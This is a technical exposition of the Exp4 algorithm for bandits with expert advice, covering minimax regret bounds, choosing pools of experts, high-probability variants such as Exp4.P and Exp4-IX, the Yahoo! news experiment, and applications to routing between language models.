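Some of Exp4's regret is unavoidable. The *minimax regret* is the lowest regret that any method can guarantee against the worst adversary, and for this problem the known upper and lower bounds on it did not match until 2025. In *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025) proved that the minimax expected regret grows as √(TK log(N/K)), up to a constant factor, when there are at least as many experts as arms and the run is long enough. With fewer experts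 than arms, the rate is √(TN), and in very short runs every method can suffer regret proportional to T.

Exp4's rate, √(TK log N), is slightly worse than this. The difference matters only when there are few experts per arm. When N is at least K², ln N is at most twice ln(N/K), so Exp4's rate is at most √2 times the optimal one. The factor is √2 with 10 arms and 100 experts, and about 3.3 with 1,000 arms and 2,000 experts.

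The better upper bound comes from Kale (2013). *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice* studies a different problem, in which the learner can consult only M of its N experts in each round, as a site might if its rules were slow or charged a fee. If M is at least about K log K, Kale's lower bound on the regret grows as √(KT · N/M), so it doubles if the site consults only a quarter of its rules. When the learner consults all of them, Kale's algorithm has regret of order √(TK log(N/K)). This is a bound on the expected regret, whereas the proof for Exp4 bounds the pseudo-regret. Seldin attributes the gain to replacing exponential weights with techniques in the style of Tsallis-INF. That algorithm's weights fall more slowly than an exponential, and it removes the factor √(ln K) from the bound for Exp3.

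Progress on the lower bound was slower, and the early results came from two simpler problems. Auer and colleagues showed that any method for K arms without experts can suffer regret of at least √(KT)/20, as long as T is at least K. The coin-flip argument for Hedge gives a lower bound that grows as √(T log N). The sum of these bounds grows as √T(√K + √(log N)), but the upper bound contains the product of √K and √(log N).

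Seldin and Lugosi closed most of the gap in 2016, with a lower bound of order √(TK log N / log K). Their proof splits the run into m separate bandit problems, each with one slightly better arm, and supplies one expert for every possible combination of best arms. That takes N = K^m experts, so m = log N / log K. Each problem lasts T/m rounds and adds regret of about √(KT/m), for a total of about √(KTm).

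The Yahoo! pool has this structure. Its five visitor clusters are five separate problems, and its 21⁵ tables are every combination of one choice per cluster. The Seldin–Lugosi rate is also achievable for such a pool, by running one copy of Tsallis-INF in each cluster. Seldin and Lugosi conjectured that their rate was achievable for every pool. Chase and colleagues disproved this, because experts that share less structure than tables can be harder to learn from.

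Two groups then proved a lower bound of the full √(TK log(N/K)), but only for restricted learners. *On the Minimax Regret for Contextual Linear Bandits and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ito, 2024) proved it for a learner that must pick an expert before seeing the round's advice. *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues, 2024) proved it for a learner under slightly tighter restrictions, along with an upper bound that improves when experts agree. Exp4 satisfies Ito's condition because, in the two-stage draw, it picks an expert using weights from earlier rounds and only then needs that expert's advice. Ito's result therefore already meant that Exp4 could not beat this rate. It remained possible that a learner that studied all the advice before choosing could.

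The table compares the rates for 21 stories and 21⁵ experts, the size of the Yahoo! pool. The last column gives each rate as a multiple of √T and leaves out the constant factors, which differ between the results.

| Result | Type | Rate | Multiple of √T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auer and colleagues | upper | √(TK ln N) | 17.9 |
| Kale | upper | √(TK ln(N/K)) | 16.0 |
| The two simpler problems combined | lower | √T(√K + √(ln N)) | 8.5 |
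| Seldin and Lugosi | lower | √(TK ln N / ln K) | 10.2 |
| Chase and colleagues | lower | √(TK ln(N/K)) | 16.0 |

### Why no method can do better

The proof by Chase and colleagues builds a situation in which one expert is slightly better than the rest and the learner cannot find it in time. Nearly all the arms come in pairs, and each pair has its own batch of experts, who recommend only those two arms. In the Yahoo! case, the 21 stories make ten pairs with one left over, and each pair has 408,410 experts. In every round, one arm of each pair has a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1. Ordinary experts pick the right arm half of the time. One special expert, hidden in one of the batches, picks it with probability ½ + ε. The leftover arm has an expected loss of ½ − ε/2 and is the best choice if no batch has a special expert.

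Each round that the learner spends on a pair outside the special batch adds ε on average to its regret against the special expert. A learner with low regret must therefore spend most of its rounds on the special batch, which it can't do if finding that batch takes too long.

Each time the learner plays either arm of a pair, it can score every expert in the batch, because the two arms' losses always sum to 1 and seeing one reveals the other. But with n experts in the batch, some ordinary ones will have good records by luck. After m plays, the luckiest of them is ahead of an average record by about √(½ m ln n), the same quantity as in the coin-flip example for Hedge. The special expert is ahead by about εm, so it stands out only after more than (ln n)/(2ε²) plays. Chase and colleagues make this precise with an inequality of Ito's, which bounds the statistical distance between a batch with a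 special expert and one without by ((1 + 4ε²)^m − 1)/n. This bound stays small until m is near (ln n)/(4ε²).

The learner has to repeat the check for about K/2 batches, because observations from one batch give no information about the others. The search therefore takes on the order of K (ln n)/ε² rounds. The adversary knows T, so it can choose ε of order √(K (ln n)/T), just small enough that the search takes longer than the whole run. The learner then loses about ε per round in a constant fraction of the T rounds, for a total of order √(TK ln n). Since n is about 2N/K, this is the claimed rate. The logarithm contains N/K instead of N because the learner only has to distinguish the special expert from the others in the same batch.

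The theorem's constants are far too small for practical use. Its proof divides by 100,000, so for the Yahoo! pool and 41 million visits it guarantees only that regret is at least two thirds of a click. The theorem establishes how regret grows with K, N and T, but estimates of the loss on a particular site have to come from the upper bounds or from experiments.

### The open case

The argument that batches are independent of each other requires an adaptive adversary. An unrestricted learner sees all the advice before it chooses an arm. If every batch received fresh advice in every round, the learner could wait to play a batch until its experts disagreed in an especially informative way, and so finish each check in fewer plays. The adversary prevents this by repeating a batch's advice until the learner plays one of that batch's arms.

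An oblivious adversary cannot do this, since it must write down all the advice before the first round. Chase and colleagues conjecture that the same rate still holds, and that the oblivious adversary in Ito's proof is already strong enough to force it on an unrestricted learner. Their result appeared in the proceedings of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of the conjecture. The best possible rate for an unrestricted learner against an oblivious adversary therefore lies somewhere between the Seldin–Lugosi bound and Kale's, or between 10.2 and 16.0 times √T in the Yahoo! example. The conjecture does not affect Exp4, because Ito's lower bound applies to it and uses an oblivious adversary.

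## Choosing the pool of experts

The regret bound compares the site only with the experts it admitted. Before the first visitor arrives, the site therefore has to choose which experts to admit, how much weight each one starts with, and whether to include one it already trusts as a fallback.

### Starting weights

The site doesn't have to start every expert with the same weight. It can give expert i any starting weight q_1(i) above zero, as long as the weights sum to one, and then compute

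q_t(i) = q_1(i) exp(−η L̂_{t−1}(i)) / Σ_j q_1(j) exp(−η L̂_{t−1}(j)).

This changes the regret proof in two places. The sum of the weights starts at 1 instead of N, and after the last round it is at least expert j's own term, q_1(j) exp(−η L̂_T(j)). Taking logarithms and dividing by η, as before, gives

E[the site's total loss] − E[expert j's total loss] ≤ ln(1/q_1(j))/η + ηKT/2.

If all experts start with equal weights, q_1(j) is 1/N and the bound is the same as before. Otherwise, each expert has its own bound, which is higher for experts with smaller initial weights.

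Suppose the site has 1,000 rules, including one it has used successfully for years. The table compares three ways to start. It gives each bound as a multiple of √(TK), which is 1,000 for 10 stories and 100,000 visitors, so an entry of 1.18 is a bound of about 1,180 lost clicks.

| Starting weights | Learning rate set for | η·√(TK) | Bound against the trusted rule | Bound against any other rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
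| Equal | the whole pool | 3.72 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| ½ for the trusted rule | the trusted rule | 1.18 | 1.18 | 7.04 |
| ½ for the trusted rule | the whole pool | 3.72 | 2.04 | 3.90 |

In the second row, each of the other 999 rules starts with a weight of 1/1,998. The learning rate is also low, because the site needs little evidence to stay with a rule that already has half the weight. A better rule therefore starts with little weight and gains it slowly, and the bound against it nearly doubles.

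Whether that is a good trade depends on how much better the best of the other rules could be than the trusted one. If it would get Δ more clicks than the trusted rule, the second row guarantees that the site finishes at most 1,177 + Δ clicks behind it, while equal weights guarantee at most 3,717 behind. The second row gives the better guarantee as long as Δ is below 2,540, or about 2.5 clicks per hundred visitors. If the trusted rule gets clicks from 3% of visitors, another rule would have to get them from about 5.5% before equal weights gave the better guarantee. In medicine, where a new drug might help 20 more patients in a hundred, equal weights are safer.

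The third row suits a site that can't guess Δ. Compared with equal weights, it lowers the bound against the trusted rule by 1,672 clicks and raises the bound against the others by only 186. In the second row, the learning rate worsens the bound more than the starting weight does.

Starting weights also let the site add speculative rules with little effect on the bound. If the site gives a million untested rules a combined 1% of the weight and scales the original rules down to 99%, the bound against each original rule rises by less than three clicks at the whole-pool learning rate. This assumes that the new rules recommend the same stories as the original ones, since adding stories would also raise the bound.

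### A fallback the site already trusts

A fallback is most useful when a sophisticated expert can fail completely. *Importance Sampling in Expensive Finite-Sum Optimization via Contextual Bandit Methods* (Menickelly, 2026) describes such a case. The method keeps a quick-to-compute approximation of each output of a computationally demanding simulation, and uses the 2002 form of Exp4 to choose a few to refresh in each step. The outputs are the arms, and the reward for refreshing one is the error in its old approximation.

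One expert estimates the curvature of each output and favours the outputs with the most. In a small example with four outputs, this expert kept choosing the first output whose curvature it detected and never refreshed the others, so the optimization diverged. The optimization converged when outputs were picked uniformly at random.

Menickelly then ran both experts, separately and mixed by Exp4, on 53 standard test problems with ten random seeds each. At a loose accuracy target, the mixture solved over 90% of the problems within the budget, while the curvature expert started fast but was less reliable. At a strict target, the uniform expert generally did better than the curvature expert, and the mixture did nearly as well as the uniform expert.

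Other recent algorithms use variants of Exp4 in similar ways. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) uses one to combine several candidate learners with a uniform expert, and *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linear Contextual Bandits with Arbitrary Adaptive Action Sets* (2026) uses another to choose among "repair experts".

A fallback offers little protection early in a run. With 10 stories and 1,000 visitors, the second row's bound against the trusted rule is 118 clicks, or 12% of the visits. Untested rules have half of the weight from the first visitor. A site that can't accept this risk should give the trusted rule a higher starting weight, but that sharply raises the bound against the other rules. At a starting weight of 0.9, with η set to match, the bound for 100,000 visitors falls to 459 clicks against the trusted rule and rises to about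 20,300 against any other.

### Why agreement makes learning cheaper

When experts agree, one click tells the site about many of them at once. McMahan and Streeter (2009), in *Tighter Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, measure agreement by taking the highest probability that any expert gives to each arm and adding these up:

S = Σ_a max_i ξ_t^i(a).

If all experts give the same advice, S is 1. If each names a single story, S is the number of different stories they name. S is never larger than K or N.

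S can replace K in the regret bound. In the proof, the squared charge of expert i contains the factor ξ_t^i(A_t) twice. The earlier argument in effect replaced one of these factors with its upper bound 1, but the highest probability that any expert gave to the drawn arm is also an upper bound. Using it instead, the sum of squares, averaged over the draw, is at most Σ_a max_i ξ_t^i(a) ℓ_t(a)², which is at most S. With η = √(2 ln N/(TS)), the regret bound becomes √(2TS ln N).

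For example, suppose each of 100 rules gives probability ½ to the most popular of 10 stories and ½ to one other story, and together the rules cover all ten. Then S is 5, and the bound for 100,000 visitors falls from 3,035 to 2,146 clicks.

The proof depends only on the sum of S over all rounds, so S can vary from round to round. A single visitor for whom every rule recommends a different story therefore adds less than one click to the bound.

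McMahan and Streeter tested the idea on Google searches for "canon 40d", a camera. They trained 90 models on nine months of ad clicks and used them as experts for the next three months. The test had 19,713 rounds and 3,567 different ads, but at most 11 ads for any one search. The regret per round was 0.580 clicks for the 2002 version of Exp4, 0.143 for Exp3 with the experts as its arms, and 0.047 for their own algorithm, NEXP.

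Exp4 did so badly because it explored all 3,567 ads equally, and nearly all of them had nothing to do with the search. With the setting the theory recommended, it picked at random every time. NEXP instead guarantees each ad a fixed fraction of the highest probability that any expert gives it, and otherwise stays as close as it can to the weighted advice. The loss form of Exp4 avoids the problem because it doesn't need forced exploration. Its bound with S = 11 is 0.071 clicks per round.

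### Eccentric experts and copies

One expert's probabilities sum to one, so adding an expert raises S by at most one. In the earlier example, 100 rules together never recommended more than three stories to the same visitor, and the bound was 1,662 clicks. Adding a rule that always recommends a fourth story raises the bound to about 1,921. If there are 1,000 stories in all, adding the uniform expert instead also raises it to about 1,921, because nearly all of that expert's probability goes to the other 997 stories. With the uniform expert in the pool, counting the recommended stories instead of using S would give 1,000 arms and a bound of over 30,000 clicks.

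A few eccentric rules therefore loosen the bound only a little. But if each of the 100 rules names a different story, S is 100 and the bound is 9,597 clicks, the same as for treating the rules as arms.

Adding copies of an expert leaves S unchanged but shifts the starting weights toward that expert. Identical experts receive identical charges, so Exp4 treats m copies exactly like one expert with m times the starting weight. If a vendor submits the same rule 901 times to a pool with 99 other rules, and all entries start with equal weights, that rule controls 90% of the recommendations for the first visitor. If the learning rate is still the one set for 100 rules, the bound against each of the other rules rises from 3,035 clicks to 3,794.

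Removing exact duplicates doesn't help if the vendor changes each copy slightly. A better defence is to give each vendor a fixed share of the starting weight and let it divide that share among its rules. The number of rules it submits then has no effect on other vendors' starting weights. Adding rules in good faith still raises the bound only slightly. For example, adding an inverted copy of each rule to correct for bias doubles the pool from 100 to 200 rules and raises the bound to 3,255 if the number of arms stays the same.

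### When experts are nearly identical

S has a flaw for experts that are almost the same. It can't fall below 1, so the bound never falls below √(2T ln N), although a pool of identical experts has no regret at all. Eldowa, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Fixed Expert Advice*, replace it with

S* = Σ_a (max_i ξ^i(a) − min_i ξ^i(a)).

Their argument starts from the probability that all experts share on an arm, which is the smallest that any of them gives it. Subtracting it from everyone's advice lowers every expert's estimated loss by the same amount, so the weights don't change, and only the part on which the experts differ adds to the sum of squares. The algorithm is still Exp4, with S* in place of S in the learning rate. They prove the bound for experts whose advice is the same in every round, but the argument also works when the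 advice varies, provided that the site has an upper limit on S*.

Suppose there are 10 stories and 10 experts, and each expert spreads 99% of its probability evenly over all the stories and puts the remaining 1% on a different favourite story. Then S is 1.09 and S* is 0.1, so using S* instead of S lowers the bound for 100,000 visitors from 708 clicks to 215. But S* doesn't improve the bound if each expert instead leaves out a different story and spreads its probability evenly over the rest. The experts are still very similar, but S* equals S because every story gets probability zero from some expert.

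Eldowa and colleagues also analyse an alternative to Exp4 that updates the arm probabilities directly and keeps them within the range that some mixture of the experts could produce. Its regret is at most √(2TK D*), where D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the most distant expert and a central distribution. D* is at most ln N, and adding copies of an expert doesn't change it.

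If the ten experts in the example put 50% on their favourites instead of 1%, this bound is 1,119 clicks, compared with 1,517 for Exp4 with S*. Exp4 has the better bound in other pools, such as those with few experts who each spread their advice over many arms. The second algorithm also requires the site to know every expert's advice in advance.

### The cost of asking everyone

*Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) reduces Exp4's computation when each expert names a single story. Only the experts that named the drawn story need their weights updated, and a suitable data structure can skip the rest. For the four million tables on the Yahoo! log, this means 194,481 updates per visit instead of 4,084,101. The method assumes instant access to a list of all the experts that share a recommendation, but for most pools the site would have to build that list by querying every expert.

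Kale's results show that asking fewer experts can raise the regret. When the site asks M of the N experts, the known rate, given in *Policy Regret for Embedding Model Routing* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2026), is √(T · min(K, M) · N/M) up to logarithms. With K = 10 stories and N = 100 rules, the rate is the same whether the site asks one rule or ten, and it falls only when the site asks more than ten.

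The first few extra experts don't help because, in the worst case, they all recommend different stories, so the one observed loss gives information about only one expert. If the site could see every story's loss, each extra expert would help from the start, and the rate would be √(TN/M).

A pool can also be too large to list. A rule with ten adjustable settings, each with 100 possible values, has 10²⁰ versions. With all of them in the pool, Exp4's regret bound is only 9,597 clicks in the 10-story example, but no computer could store a weight for each version.

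Dai and colleagues avoid storing weights for a similar problem, in which a search service sends each query to one of several embedding models, which match queries to items by turning both into vectors. Each routing policy scores the models with a quadratic function of the query, and the algorithm adjusts the coefficients by gradient steps. Its regret grows with the small dimension of the models' internal representations, while a plain gradient method's regret would grow with the much larger dimension of the query. They prove this for a linearized form of regret, so the result isn't directly comparable with Exp4's.

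### Routing between language models

Much recent work applies bandit algorithms to language models. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026), in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, reviewed over 100 papers in which bandits choose prompts, tools, models and other things. Papers often call the models "experts" even when they are arms. A model is an arm if the system picks it to answer a question and sees a score only for that answer, and an expert if it recommends one of several options.

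In routing, the arms are models. *ParetoBandit* (2026) studies routing under a limit on the average cost per request, and notes that running all K models on every prompt would multiply the cost by K. Exp4 fits this problem if the experts are routing rules, which cost almost nothing to consult. One such rule might send code to an expensive model and everything else to a cheap one.

The pool should contain rules that route different prompts to different models, because the best single model may be a weak benchmark. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports win rates for six older models on the Nectar dataset, where GPT-4 judged their answers to 183,000 prompts. The best of them, GPT-4-0613, won only 32% of the time.

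Their own method uses a relative of LinUCB instead of Exp4, with a vector representing the prompt as the context. It is designed for settings where nobody scores most answers. After a model has answered a set number of prompts, the method has a judge score one of that model's past answers, choosing the one whose prompt would most reduce the uncertainty about the model. In a simulation with 60,000 prompts and 10,000 scores, its regret was 1,839, compared with 2,538 for a version that always had the current answer scored. With 1,000 scores, the gap was much smaller, at 3,583 against 3,790.

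Exp4 still works if the system scores only a random fraction r of the answers, provided it also divides the observed losses by r. The loss estimates remain unbiased, but the regret bound grows by a factor of 1/√r. For 100 routing rules, six models and 60,000 prompts, scoring one answer in six raises the bound from 1,821 to 4,460.

Of these routers, the most similar to Exp4 is CABS-D, from *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026). It mixes two learners using exponential weights and importance-weighted losses. One learner uses only observed scores. The other, CABS-C, also uses predicted scores for some of the models that the system didn't call. Unlike in Exp4, the losses assigned to CABS-C include those predictions. The first learner is a fallback in case the predictions are poor.

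Sridhar and colleagues tested the routers on three benchmarks, scoring each answer by its accuracy minus a penalty for its cost. The fallback mattered most on the SPROUT benchmark when the penalty was high, where the neural-network version of CABS-C scored 0.401 alone and 0.588 in the mixture. When the penalty was low, the same mixture scored slightly less than CABS-C alone, 0.743 against 0.756. CABS-D, using the better of its linear and neural versions in each setting, beat the strongest competing online learner by an average of about 7.0%, 2.3% and 0.8% on the three benchmarks.

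### Language models as experts

A language model can also serve as an expert that recommends arms, although a pool of 20 large models needs 20 calls per decision. Menickelly tried Gemini 3.1 Pro in this role, asking it at each step for 40 probabilities, one for each part of a physics simulation. He ran it as the only expert, so the test doesn't show how Exp4 would have weighted it. Over 30 trials, it reached four or five digits of accuracy with fewer evaluations than random choice, but beyond that random choice did equally well.

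Gemini often returned negative numbers or too many entries, so Menickelly took absolute values and cut off the excess. A site that uses Exp4 must make such repairs and rescale the numbers to sum to one before it draws the arm, and it must log the repaired advice. Without specific hints in the prompt, Gemini's advice also roughly reproduced the method of the curvature expert, which was already available.

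A more serious problem is that a language model may rely on the names of the arms more than on the results. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, had three models choose between three arms with fixed average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. The prompt showed the average reward so far for each arm. In one condition, the labels were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", either in the correct order or with the top and bottom swapped. In another, the labels were random codes.

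The table gives the regret when the prompt presented the arms as clothes to recommend and the rewards had no noise. A regret of 0 means always choosing the best arm, and 1 means always choosing the worst. Choosing at random would give 0.5 on average. UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that ignores the arms' names, had a regret of 0.15.

| Model | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Random codes |
|---|---|---|---|
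| Qwen3-32B | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

With swapped labels, Qwen and OLMo did much worse than random choice, even though trying each arm once would have revealed the best. Gemini usually followed the rewards, but its regret rose to 0.56 when the clothing names suggested the wrong arm. Warning the models in the prompt that names might mislead usually lowered regret in the swapped condition, though by very different amounts across models and scenarios. Negative rewards made the models try more arms.

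Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, and none of the three models was among the strongest of 2026. The results are still a reason not to let a language model judge its own record. Exp4 instead weights the model by its observed losses, regardless of how the model interprets the names.

Replacing names with random codes protects against misleading names but also discards useful ones, and useful names brought Qwen and OLMo almost to zero regret. A site can include the same model in the pool twice, once with the real names and once with codes. With three arms and 1,000 rounds, Exp4's bound for that pool is at most about 64 more losses than the better of the two would incur.

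## Guarding against a bad single run

A news site runs Exp4 only once, but the regret bound of √(2TK ln N) applies to the average over possible runs, where very good runs can offset very bad ones.

*On First-Order Bounds, Variance and Gap-Dependent Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (Pogodin and Lattimore, 2019) proves that, on some two-armed problems, Exp3 without uniform exploration has regret of at least T/4 with a probability that doesn't shrink as T grows. This version of Exp3 is the same as the loss form of Exp4 with one constant expert per arm.

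Suppose a site has two stories and 100,000 visitors, and the loss is the fraction of the story a visitor leaves unread. For each of the first 50,000 visitors, story 1 has a loss of almost ½ and story 2 has a loss of 0. After that, story 1 has a loss of 0 and story 2 has a loss of 1. Story 1 is the better choice for the whole run, with a total loss of about 25,000 against story 2's 50,000.

With the recommended learning rate, 0.00263, the site soon favours story 2. The adversary can choose story 1's exact loss so that the story's estimated total loss stalls near 4,400 after about 9,000 visitors. The site then shows story 1 with probability about 1 in 107,000.

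In about seven runs out of ten, the site doesn't show story 1 again before the halfway point. When story 2 starts to fail, its estimated loss passes 4,400 within a few thousand visitors, and the site switches to story 1. The site finishes with a total loss about 20,000 lower than the best single story's.

In the other three runs, the site shows story 1 once more in the first half. That visitor adds an estimated loss of ½ × 107,000, or about 53,700, which raises story 1's estimated total to 58,000. Story 2's estimated total reaches only about 50,000 by the end, so the site never switches back, and the site's regret is about 25,000.

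The average regret over all these runs is about −6,000, well below the bound of 527, and the estimates are unbiased. But story 1's true loss halfway through a run is about 25,000, and the site's estimate of it is nearly always either 4,400 or 58,000.

The uniform exploration in the 2002 version of Exp4 limits such jumps only weakly. γ can't be much larger than 1/√T if the regret is to stay low, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that the variance of an arm's estimated total can then still be of order T^(3/2). The typical error is the square root of that, T^(3/4), or about 5,600 for 100,000 visitors.

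Beygelzimer and colleagues note that the original Exp4 can have regret per round of order T^(−1/4) in a single run, although its regret per round averaged over runs shrinks as T^(−1/2). To cut its regret per round to a tenth, a site would need 10,000 times as many visitors at the first rate, compared with 100 times as many at the second.

### Two remedies that fail

Beygelzimer and colleagues show that two versions of an obvious safeguard against bad luck fail, even if the rewards of each arm come from a fixed distribution. Both versions keep a set of plausible experts, meaning those whose records don't yet rule them out as the best, and choose at random among them.

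The first version picks uniformly among the arms that at least one plausible expert recommends. Suppose that every visitor would click on story 1 and none on story 2. In each round, one of 100 rules, chosen at random, recommends story 2 and the other 99 recommend story 1. Each rule is wrong for only about 1,000 of 100,000 visitors, so all of them remain plausible. But in every round some rule recommends each story, so the site shows story 2 half the time and loses about 50,000 clicks. Exp4 would show story 2 about 1% of the time, because only one rule in a hundred recommends it.

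The second version follows one plausible expert picked at random. This gives each arm a probability in proportion to its support, but it fails when there is a single good expert among a great many bad ones. Suppose 200,000 rules always recommend a story that nobody clicks on, and one rule recommends a story that everybody clicks on. Over 100,000 visitors, the site has a 61% chance of never following the good rule. If that happens, it gets no clicks and has no evidence that any rule is better than the rest, so it can't eliminate any of them.

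The loss form of Exp4 solves this case quickly because each failure lowers the weights of all 200,000 bad rules. After about 1,100 visitors, the good rule has half of the total weight.

Another simple method does work when visitors and their clicks come from a fixed distribution. The site shows random stories for on the order of T^(2/3) rounds, then follows the rule that did best. Its regret also grows as T^(2/3), which is faster than √T.

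### Exp4.P

Exp4.P, by Beygelzimer and colleagues, combines Exp4 with Exp3.P, a method by Auer and colleagues for bandits without experts. Exp4.P uses rewards and updates the weights differently from the 2002 version of Exp4. The site chooses δ, the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails.

Every arm has a minimum probability p_min = √(ln N / (KT)), and the arm probabilities are

p_t(a) = (1 − K p_min) Σ_i q_t(i) ξ_t^i(a) + p_min.

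After the site observes a reward, it computes each expert's estimated reward ŷ_t(i) in the usual way. It also computes

v̂_t(i) = Σ_a ξ_t^i(a) / p_t(a),

which is an upper limit on the variance of that estimate. The expert's weight is then multiplied by

exp( (p_min/2) · ( ŷ_t(i) + v̂_t(i) · √(ln(N/δ) / (KT)) ) ).

The second term inside the brackets is a bonus for uncertainty. With 10 stories, 100 rules, 100,000 visitors and δ = 0.01, the square root is 0.00303 and p_min is 0.00215. If the site shows a rule's story with probability ½, the rule has v̂ = 2 and gets a bonus of 0.006 clicks. If the site shows the story with the minimum probability, the rule has v̂ = 466 and gets a bonus of 1.41 clicks, more than the average of one click per visitor it would earn if everyone clicked. This bonus alone multiplies the rule's weight by about 4.6 after 1,000 visitors. As the weight grows, the site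 shows the story more often and the bonus shrinks.

The bonus biases the estimates upward, most of all for rules whose stories the site rarely shows. But with probability at least 1 − δ, no rule's true total exceeds its estimated total plus its bonuses by more than √(KT ln(N/δ)), which is 3,035 clicks here. A few unlucky draws can therefore no longer make a good rule disappear.

Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

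6√(KT ln(N/δ)).

In the example this is about 18,200 clicks, six times the bound on the average. The theorem requires ln(N/δ) to be at most KT. It also requires a uniform expert in the pool, as does the theorem for the 2002 version.

Exp4.P can also handle an infinite family of rules for choosing between two stories, provided that visitors come from a fixed distribution. The site first shows random stories, then groups the rules that gave the same advice for all of those visitors. It keeps one rule from each group and runs Exp4.P on these. The regret bound depends on the family's VC dimension, a standard measure of its flexibility. With a VC dimension of 10, 100,000 visitors and δ = 0.01, the random phase lasts about 4,600 visitors and the bound is about 41,700 clicks. No method can give such a guarantee for every family of finite VC dimension against an adaptive adversary.

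Exp3.P's bonus adds a small constant divided by p_t(a) to each arm's estimated reward. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) uses this form of the bonus to get a guarantee that holds with high probability.

### Exp4-IX

Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, found a simpler way to limit the damage. Exp4-IX, where IX stands for "implicit exploration", is the loss form of Exp4 with one change. The estimated loss of the drawn arm is

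ℓ_t(a) / (p_t(a) + γ),

where γ is a small constant. There is no uniform exploration, no bonus and no need for a uniform expert. Neu recommends setting γ to half the learning rate, with η at its usual value. In the running example, γ is 0.00152.

The constant γ makes loss estimates too low on average. The average estimate is the true loss times p/(p + γ), which is 99.7% of the true loss for a story with probability ½, 97% for one with probability 0.05, and 50% for one with probability 0.00152. Like the bonus in Exp4.P, this favours experts whose recommendations the site rarely follows.

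It also caps every estimate at 1/γ, or 659 in the example. In the two-story problem, where γ would be 0.00132, showing story 1 once more could add at most 380 to its estimated total, instead of 53,700.

The proof that this is enough is short. For the drawn arm, the new estimate is at most ln(1 + 2γℓ̂)/(2γ), where ℓ̂ is the ordinary estimate. Therefore exp(2γ × new estimate) is at most 1 + 2γℓ̂, and its average over the draw is at most 1 + 2γℓ, which is at most exp(2γℓ). It follows that the quantity

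exp(2γ × (estimated total − true total))

has an average of at most 1 after any number of rounds. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the estimated total exceeds the true one by more than x is at most exp(−2γx). Applying this to all N experts at once shows that, with probability 1 − δ, no expert's estimated total is more than ln(N/δ)/(2γ) too high. In the example, with δ = 0.01, this is 3,035.

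Neu's theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of Exp4-IX is at most

2√(2KT ln N) + (√(2KT / ln N) + 1) · ln(2/δ).

For the running example this is 6,070 + 3,497, or about 9,570 clicks. The table shows how both bounds change with δ.

| Probability of failure δ | Exp4.P | Exp4-IX |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15,770 | 8,050 |
| 0.01 | 18,210 | 9,570 |
| 0.0001 | 22,300 | 12,610 |

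A site has to choose δ before it runs Exp4.P, so each entry in that column is for a different setting of the algorithm. Exp4-IX doesn't need δ, so every bound in its column applies to the same run. If the site tunes Exp4-IX to a particular δ, the bound becomes 2√(2KT ln(N/δ)), which is about 8,580 at δ = 0.01.

A regret bound that holds for every δ also limits expected regret against an adaptive adversary, which the average-regret proof for Exp4 did not do. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi derive this limit for Exp3.P by averaging the bound over all values of δ. The same calculation for Exp4-IX limits expected regret to about 7,190 clicks in the example.

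A test of Exp4 code can check that the sum of each expert's weight times its charge equals the observed loss. For Exp4-IX, the sum should instead equal the observed loss times p/(p + γ), where p is the probability of the drawn arm.

### What the protection costs in practice

In the example, Exp4.P shows a random story to 2.1% of visitors, or about 2,100 people, even after it has learned which stories are bad. Neu argues that this kind of forced exploration is why algorithms with high-probability guarantees tend to perform poorly in simple problems.

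*PAC-Bayes-Bernstein Inequality for Martingales and its Application to Multiarmed Bandits* (2011) compares Exp3 with Exp3.P.1, a variant of Exp3.P, on two arms that pay off 50% and 60% of the time. Over ten million rounds, Exp3.P.1 had so much more regret than Exp3 that the paper leaves Exp3.P.1 off the graph.

Neu compared Exp3, Exp3.P and Exp3-IX, the versions without expert advice, on ten arms over a million rounds. Eight arms had an average loss of 0.5 throughout, and the ninth had 0.4. The tenth had 0.6 in the first half and 0.1 in the second. He ran each algorithm 50 times at learning rates from 0.01 to 100 times the recommended value. Exp3-IX had much lower regret than Exp3.P, and it handled the change halfway through over a wider range of learning rates than Exp3. In several of his experiments, the IX algorithms drew every arm roughly √T times, even without explicit exploration.

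### The Yahoo! experiment

Beygelzimer and colleagues tested Exp4.P on the Yahoo! log, with the same pool of tables serving as the experts. The log covers nine days and 253 articles. Yahoo! had chosen the featured article at random for these visits, so the researchers could estimate without bias how often visitors would have clicked under another algorithm.

The visits were divided into two "buckets", a common practice on websites. In the learning bucket, the algorithm explores and updates its weights. In the deployment bucket, the site always follows the algorithm's current best guess and learns nothing from the clicks. The deployment bucket is usually much larger, so its click rate matters more to the site.

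The competitors were the 2002 version of Exp4 and an ε-greedy variant of Exp4.P, which explores less. Exp4.P ran with δ = 0.01 and a modified minimum probability. It raised only the article probabilities that fell below the minimum, which wastes fewer visits on bad articles than mixing in the uniform distribution. The table gives click rates as multiples of the rate for random choice.

| Bucket | Exp4.P | Exp4 | ε-greedy |
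|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Deployment | 1.65 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

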